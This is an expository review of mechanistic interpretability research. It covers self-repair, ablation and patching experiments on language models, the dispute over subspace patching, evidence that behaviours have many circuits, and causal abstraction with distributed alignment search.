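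Language models appear to contain OR-like arrangements. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification and found *name mover* heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, other heads, the *backup name movers*, partly took over. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures it by comparing a component's direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through other components, with its total effect, which also includes other components' responses. If later components compensate, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

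A single ablation can't show how the compensation works. Suppose a head directly adds 4 to the logit difference, but removing its signal lowers the difference by only 3. A normally inactive backup may have switched on and added 1, or a later component that always subtracts a quarter of what the head adds may have stopped subtracting. These explanations are observationally equivalent if we can only remove the whole signal. If we remove half of it, the subtraction should shrink by half, while a backup with a high threshold would stay inactive.

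Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of graded test on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose λ of these neurons' signal and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. To each unit's contributions they fitted a line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the contribution at a dose of zero and the slope γ is the unit's response to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning that the unit opposed the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models.

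In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern on indirect object identification, and all seven opposed the signal. For these seven, the evidence favours opposition that is always present over a backup that switches on. It does not rule out backups elsewhere. The other three heads did not fit the pattern, the main experiments covered only one task, and the linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

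### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons did not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses smaller models to examine what such a demonstration establishes.

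In study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons with large effects under zero ablation. The margin is the score of the correct option minus that of the other. Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin on rephrased questions, and on ten new questions it fell by 24%.

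This result meets one standard for good evidence, from *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which requires an effect that exceeds matched controls on data not used to select the components. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation of 0.12 from a neuron's average on other questions.

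Both results are correct. Zero ablation showed that the model relies on the roughly constant values these neurons supply. Resampling tested whether the neurons carry information about the particular question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they do.

Study 2 used 20 two-step questions like the riddle. Yavuz kept a question only if the model answered it and both of its steps correctly, with a margin of at least 1. For each remaining question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer *flips* if the model then scores the first step's answer ("Simba") above the correct one ("Scar"). Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

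Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, as in study 1. The smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that each flipped the answer and had no neurons in common.

| Model | Questions included | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
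| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two separate parts of the group could each produce the flip alone, like the two inputs of an OR gate. Patching identifies the effect of any particular subset, but in these cases no unique set of neurons produces the flip. Similarly, searches of whole networks can find several circuits for one task.

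Whether disjoint subsets of neurons can each flip the model's answer depends partly on the model's confidence. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Arithmetic partly explains this difference. If the neurons' effects simply added up, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if together they moved the margin by more than twice its starting size, which is easier when the margin is small. The effects were close to additive, although subsets had somewhat less effect on average than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results.

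Yavuz adds several other caveats. The subsets come from 12 preselected neurons, chosen mainly for their individual effects, so the search could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The models are small, and the interventions changed only the last token's activations. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from scores and did not check what text they produce. The four subsets whose text Yavuz did check, all for the Lion King question in Qwen, had two neurons in common. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by a median of 85 to 92%, so part of the effect is disruption that does not require "Simba" in particular.

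### The dispute over subspace patching

A property of the input may correspond to one direction in a component's activations. To test this, researchers patch only along that direction, changing the base activation so that its projection on the direction matches the source's. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a direction by training it so that patching along it produces the output that a hypothesis predicts.

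Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch of this kind can succeed misleadingly. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and output 2h2 + h3, which always equals x. The third unit carries the signal. They call the first unit *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second *dormant* because it is connected to the output but is always zero.

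With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h3 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching instead along the diagonal between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch uses the variation in h1 to move h2 away from zero, even though h2 is zero on every input.

The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first in the sentence. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means the difference fell to zero and a negative percentage means it grew.

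| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction, minus the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "the next weights" are those that determine where the name mover heads attend. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream direction faithful and the MLP direction an illusion. Patching the whole MLP does not reduce the logit difference at all, and the trained MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't affect the output on its own is removed.

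Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the three-unit network, even the direction of h3 fails the test that removes the ignored part of a direction before patching. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do with the directions they patch, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would widen the gap. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so in this network the test can't distinguish the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful from the one they call illusory.

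Wu and colleagues also point out that the network can be described in more than one way. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and in terms of the original units, h3 contributes all of it. We can instead describe the first two units by their two diagonals, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Patching along the first raises the output by 4 and patching along the second lowers it by 4, while h3 still raises it by 4. In this description the network computes x − x + x, with two signals that cancel, and both descriptions are exactly true.

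Makelov and colleagues had already accepted that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two signals that cancel each other, and that they had no definition of a ground-truth explanation. They considered cancellation unlikely because they could find similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also argued that attention heads and MLPs are natural units of explanation because they perform different kinds of computation.

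Makelov and colleagues hold that a correct explanation must describe the route the signal takes when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues consider an explanation correct to the extent that it predicts what the network does under interventions on the matching activations, including on examples not used in training. The MLP direction does poorly by that standard, since it changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a large shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

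Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In six small models, patching DAS directions trained in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

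Much of this excess comes from the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Patching the entire last state before the output has exactly the total effect of changing the prompt. Directions trained with the usual objective had a median effect 1.6 to 3 times that size, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the total effect differed from it by a median of 3%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz write that comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation does not show whether the direction's effect is an illusion. In the three-unit network, the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so the size of the effect can't show whether it is an illusion. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

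The two numbers estimate different estimands. The −8% from patching the entire layer 8 MLP measures how much of the name-order signal passes through the MLP as a whole. The 46.7% measures how far a change along the trained direction can move the output, but it is not evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

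## Does a behaviour have one circuit?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" behind a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) collects such phrases from six papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification. The phrase implies that the circuit is identified, meaning that only one part of the network passes the tests. Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons suggest otherwise, but they came from only 12 preselected neurons. To count the circuits in a whole network, we would have to test every part of it, which is feasible only if the network is tiny.

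### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute logical functions such as XOR. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A full explanation has to specify which logic gates the network uses and where in the network each gate is. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both routes, which took four searches:

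- *Circuits.* They ran every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output as a network of its own, with everything else deleted. A circuit is perfect if its answers match the full network's on all the test data.
- *Interpretations.* For each perfect circuit, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that each neuron could be computing, given some cut-off between activations that count as 0 and as 1.
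- *Algorithms.* They listed the formulas that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT and are shallow enough to fit in the network. There are 56.
- *Mappings.* For a given formula, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A mapping is perfect if patching those neurons changes the network's output exactly as the formula predicts, for every pair of base and source inputs. They counted only *minimal* mappings, a condition that removes near-duplicates.

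The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas in this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each formula.

The 85 is a complete count. The number of interpretations is a lower bound, because the search left out gates spread over several neurons. The 159 is a lower bound on the number of mappings across all formulas, because 54 formulas were not tested.

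A behaviour can have several explanations without conflict if they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations *incompatible* only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They say that most of the explanations they found are incompatible.

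But some of the differences are very small. For one circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations. In one, the output neuron computes "not p", and in another it computes "q and not p", where p and q are the two neurons in the second hidden layer. These differ only when p and q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs.

Other differences are larger. In 12 of the 24 interpretations, a particular neuron computes NAND (not both inputs are 1), and in the other 12 it computes NOR (neither input is 1). The neuron's activation falls as the number of ones in the input rises, so a low cut-off makes it NAND and a high cut-off makes it NOR. The interpretations disagree because the method allows only two values for a neuron that has three levels of activation. A researcher who allowed variables with three values could say that the neuron counts ones, instead of having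 to choose between NAND and NOR.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The interpretation counts are again lower bounds, because here they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

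Training one network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations up to four functions, after which the number did not change significantly. A network that computes more functions has fewer spare neurons, which may be why fewer explanations fit. Training does not seem to cause the multiple explanations, since untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had more than one.

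They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers have up to 784 units, too many to search, but its last four layers have only 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. These last four layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the early layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the early layers have at least one. This condition is easy to meet, because the early layers together reproduce their own output.

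### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

Two sufficiently different circuits for the same behaviour are enough to show that its circuit isn't unique, even though nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such pairs in GPT-2 small. It represented the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component. The search gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e, and σ(l_e), a value between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping that edge. The search adjusts these numbers to find a small set of edges that can do the task alone and whose removal leaves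 the rest of the network unable to do it.

To find a different circuit, they run the search again with an added penalty:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e already selected

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph. Reusing an edge now has a cost, so the search reuses one only if it helps enough with the task. When Chen and colleagues test a circuit, they set all other edges to zero, and they count an answer as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one.

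On indirect object identification, they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 of the 2,351 edges found in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, they found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

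The two circuits overlap much more in their components than in their edges. They share 64.2% of their attention heads and MLPs, so they differ mainly in how these are connected. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random starting points found circuits sharing 18.5% of their edges.

Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. The last row of the table makes this hard to judge, because removing circuit A leaves 93% of circuit B's edges in place but lowers the model's accuracy to about chance. So B does not sustain performance without A, as one input to an OR gate would. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the thousands of other edges disrupt B unless A is present. The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task when everything else is switched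 off, but not that the model uses both.

### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits, which averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 edges, but only 11 were in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The 11 shared edges can also be read as evidence that the circuits have a common core. Each circuit contained about 3% of the graph, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The number of common edges fell to 11 at the 16th search and then stayed there, even though the penalty discouraged reusing them. These 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate.

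Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, and found one with three edges. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from that head to the logits. This circuit alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing its edges from the 20 circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded all three edges never found a circuit with accuracy above 80%.

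In the full model, however, none of the three edges was indispensable on its own. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because the three edges form a chain and removing one is enough to break it.

The evidence from GPT-2 therefore rules out circuit A as the only circuit for the task more clearly than it rules out a shared core. No search so far has refuted the claim that high-accuracy circuits for the task need at least some of these three edges.

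### Why different circuits can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues explain their results with an argument about sums. Suppose that six edges add these amounts to the logit difference on two prompts, and that a circuit needs a total of 6 to match the full model:

| Edge | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

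On prompt 1, the pairs ab, cd and ef each add up to 6, so there are three matching circuits with no edges in common. On prompt 2, cd adds up to only 2, so only ab and ef of the three still match.

In the general case, each edge has a list of D = N × m numbers, one for its effect on each of the m outputs for each of the N prompts. The proof divides the possible totals into boxes of width δ. If no edge changes any output by more than B, the totals for circuits with s edges fall into at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more such circuits than boxes, at least two share a box, so their effects on every output differ by at most δ. If one box holds enough circuits, two of them must also share few edges.

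The theorem rests on three assumptions. Removing an edge must delete one term from a sum, which requires leaving out the model's normalisation layers. The effects of the edges must add up approximately, as they do in the table. Finally, the full model must score its answer above the alternatives by some margin γ, and a circuit's scores must stay within δ of the full model's, with δ less than γ/2, so that the top-scoring answer can't change.

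The counting argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but they could agree on the wrong answers. They agree with the full model because of the last assumption, that circuits stay close to it.

There may also be too few circuits for the theorem to guarantee that any two match. In the version of the graph used for the proof, each head and each MLP has one removable edge, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and 2^156 possible circuits. The formula for the number of boxes gives at least 2^D, so with 156 or more prompts there are at least as many boxes as circuits, even if we record only one number per prompt. The graph used in the experiments has many more edges and therefore many more circuits. Still, the theorem is better read as an account of how rival circuits could arise than as a proof that GPT-2 must contain them.

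### Does richer evidence narrow the set?

The same formula implies that matching circuits should be rarer when they must match more outputs, because D is larger. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. They ran one set of searches for circuits that give the right name, and another for circuits that reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

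| Circuits had to match | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task answer | 0.064 | 35 of 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| The full output distribution | 0.340 | 226 of 787 | 499 | 96.95% |

On a second task, completing a Python function's documentation, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344. The larger circuits don't explain the increase, because two random sets, each with 1.5% of the edges, would overlap by less than 0.01.

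Richer evidence seems to shrink the set of circuits that fit, but more than one remains. Any circuit that reproduced the model's full output distribution exactly would also give the model's answer, while many circuits that give that answer get the rest of the distribution wrong. The decline that Méloux and colleagues saw when they trained one network on several functions fits the same pattern.

The 0.340 is only the lowest overlap these searches found. Chen and colleagues could not add their overlap penalty to Edge Pruning, and in their own method the penalty cut the overlap from 18.5% to 4.1%. Circuits that match the full distribution and overlap by much less than 0.340 may well exist.

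Chen and colleagues also warn that the higher overlap may come from edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name. A circuit that reproduces the full distribution must also get the probabilities of "the" and "him" right. The two sets of searches therefore have different estimands. The first is the part of the network that can choose between two names, and the second is the part that can make the whole prediction. A researcher who wants to explain the choice of name can't get a more precise answer simply by switching to the second.

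Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a further test on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, as in completing "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time as long as the full output distribution stays close to the original, and repeated each search on fresh sequences of the same kind. The resulting circuits overlapped by an average of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, and overlap was mostly lower in larger models. Matching the full distribution did not produce a unique circuit here either.

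### Is zero ablation to blame?

Méloux et al. and Chen et al. both test a circuit by deleting the rest of the model. Bleher's objection to zeroing neurons also applies here, because the isolated circuit might succeed by a method that the intact model never uses.

The three-edge circuit is probably an example. An attention head needs information from earlier components to select which tokens to attend to. Head 10.7 receives none in this circuit, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", John appears twice and Mary once, so even attention would lower John's score more and leave Mary ahead. If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer from a head that, in the intact model, mainly attends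 to the correct name and lowers its score.

Zero ablation also makes circuits less stable. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 several times, changing only the arbitrary order in which it considered the heads within each layer. When they replaced removed edges with values from another prompt, 174 of the 608 edges used in any circuit (29%) appeared in all of them. When they used zeros instead, 302 of 6,951 edges (4%) did.

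But zero ablation can't be the whole explanation. The lowest overlap in the Edge Pruning experiment, 0.064, came from circuits tested with values from other prompts instead of zeros, and Bayat Makou and colleagues also used values from other prompts. In some cases, changing the ablation reduces the number of rival circuits but still leaves more than one.

### Should the sparsest circuit win?

If several circuits pass the tests, one option is to choose the smallest. Koopmans and Reiersol allowed simplicity as a possible basis for a model, so preferring sparse circuits could count as an identifying assumption. This assumption has some appeal because mechanistic interpretability depends on the hope that a small part of a network accounts for most of its performance on any given task.

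A weak version of the rule is easy to defend: no part of a circuit should be removable without causing errors. Méloux and colleagues count every perfect circuit, including the entire network and others that consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus useless parts. The weak rule excludes these, but it can't choose between circuits when neither contains the other. Circuits A and B in GPT-2, for example, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and their overlap is only 4.1%.

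A stronger rule would pick A because it has 131 fewer edges. Méloux and colleagues object that one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and report that sparsity could not identify a single explanation in their experiments. Sparsity also doesn't settle what a circuit computes, since the circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest in its network.

The smallest circuit also depends on how much error we tolerate. A researcher who accepts accuracy within 15 percentage points of the full model's would choose the three-edge circuit over the larger ones, but that circuit probably works by a trick that the full model doesn't use. Sparsity would be a good guide to the mechanism only if training tended to produce sparse mechanisms, and the size of a circuit is not evidence that it does.

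### One task or several?

Researchers may find several circuits because they have treated several tasks as one. Indirect object identification includes sentences that begin "Mary and John" and sentences that begin "John and Mary", and a model might handle these differently.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, give evidence that a model can use different circuits for the same behaviour on different prompts. Their method traces the circuit for a single prompt by starting from the components that directly affect the answer and working backwards through the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. The circuits fall into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 they depend mostly on the order of the names in the prompt, and in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording.

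Standard methods would not reveal such a mixture. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

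| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit does as well as the specialised ones, and 98% of its edges are in at least one of them. A high score therefore can't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three, or active and passive sentences. They tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 at recalling the first object but 0.27 at recalling the eighth.

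These differences are a good reason to define tasks more narrowly, but they don't explain why there are two circuits, A and B. Chen and colleagues found both circuits on an equal mixture of the two name orders, and each circuit answered every prompt correctly in either order.

Narrower tasks can even have more circuits. Chen and colleagues split the prompts by name order and found sparse circuits that performed well on each order without the three core edges. When the orders were mixed, every circuit without those edges had stayed below 80%. A circuit for one order has to match the model on fewer kinds of prompt, so more circuits can pass.

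### Components, neurons and edges

Whether a behaviour has one circuit also depends on what the circuits are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of whole components (heads and MLPs) with circuits of single MLP neurons, on six tasks in five models. For each prompt, the circuit is the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect on the model's answer. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in the circuits for at least half of its prompts.

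| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits are nearly the same from one prompt to the next, but they are not specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit damages performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to the task, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. In a test on one model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

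The stability of component circuits is not a sign that researchers have identified the mechanism for a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, were in the circuits for all six tasks. A search that returned these 17 every time would be very consistent but would reveal little about how the model adds numbers.

The result also depends on how researchers estimate each unit's effect. Two estimation methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of these methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuits more than changing the task did.

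### Different edges, same mechanism?

Two lists of edges might also be partial descriptions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argue. They searched for circuits in the five Pythia models using words from four frequency bands, from common to rare, and a mixture of the bands, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which might suggest that the models use a different mechanism to copy rare words.

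To test this, they took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges helped on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model, whereas a special mechanism for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Only 1 to 2% of these added edges appeared in every repeat of the search. Edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

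The tests can detect a real difference between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory", and checked that the models used different components for each. The same tests showed that the circuits for the two cues differed in what they did as well as in their edges.

They conclude that a search picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. In the copying task, 85 to 100% of the edges in the well-known part of the mechanism were common to all five conditions. This part consists of heads that attend to the previous token and *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

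Chen and colleagues' circuits differ more than these do, and sharing 64.2% of components does not show that circuits work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against judging circuits by their components. When they kept every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, rather than only the edges the search had chosen, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Where the gain was largest, most of the accuracy depended on edges the search had left out.

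Whether a behaviour has one circuit therefore depends on how specifically we describe the circuit. If a circuit is an exact list of edges, the searches in GPT-2 and Pythia show that it is not identified, even for a single set of weights. The claim that induction heads do the copying is less specific, and it holds for all the circuits found in the copying experiments. To establish it fully, we would also have to know that no circuit without induction heads can pass the same tests, and we can't learn that from a search that wasn't designed to avoid them.

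## Can experiments show which algorithm a network runs?

The claim that induction heads copy repeated text describes an algorithm as well as a set of components, and researchers would like to establish such descriptions for other behaviours. They usually write down a candidate algorithm, change one of its variables, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check that both give the same answer. More than one algorithm can pass this test, as two different formulas did for Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network. How much the test can show depends largely on how freely researchers may choose which activations correspond to which variable.

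### Causal abstraction

The theory of *causal abstraction* defines what counts as a corresponding change. Let L be a network and H an algorithm, both written as structural causal models. We assign a separate group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm, and a function that translates the group's values into a value of that variable. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call H a *constructive abstraction* of L if

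τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention I ← i, which sets the network variables I to the values i. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it on x and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same state.

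Their example is a network that computes AND from two binary inputs, p and q:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The proposed algorithm copies p into a variable V1 and q into a variable V2, and outputs V1 AND V2. Suppose we match V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. We run both the algorithm and the network on the base input (0, 1), but patch V1 and h1 with their values from the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, V1 becomes 1 and V2 is already 1, so the output is true. In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is false, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under this matching.

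The weights of this network rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, we get new coordinates y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals p, and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equals q. If we then match V1 with y1 and repeat the test, patching changes (y1, y2) from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives activations that sum to 1.88, so the network outputs true. The two routes now agree for every pair of inputs, although we changed only the alignment map.

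### Searching for an alignment map

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, to find such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets. DAS then repeats three steps:

- Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
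- Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
- Work out what the algorithm would have answered after the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's answer comes closer to it.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The final score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

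They tested DAS on a *hierarchical equality* task. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is true if the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on this task and compared three algorithms that all solve it. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates involved in the intervention, IIA was as follows, where guessing would give about 50%:

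| What the algorithm computes first | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The interventions distinguished these algorithms, although the network's ordinary answers could not. The rotation mattered, because a brute-force search that matched variables with groups of unrotated neurons reached only 60% for the best algorithm.

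A perfect score can still fit more than one account. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Layer 9 perfectly matched an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But the coordinates for that variable could be split almost perfectly (up to 98% IIA) into one part for each word's identity. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave about 50%, which supports the claim that it had computed the relation.

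### Any network, any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow every invertible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* We could list all possible inputs one after another, as we could with texts of finite length.
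- *No lost information.* Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- *Reachable answers.* In every layer, some setting of the activations makes the network give each possible answer.
- *Enough room.* The network has a separate neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- *Correct answers.* The network solves the task.

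The theorem covers interventions that set a variable to a value it takes on some input, possibly after other interventions of this kind. Activation patching can also set variables only to such values.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. Smaller networks can violate it. For example, the XOR network that computes OR and AND in its hidden layer has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map can recover the first input from that layer.

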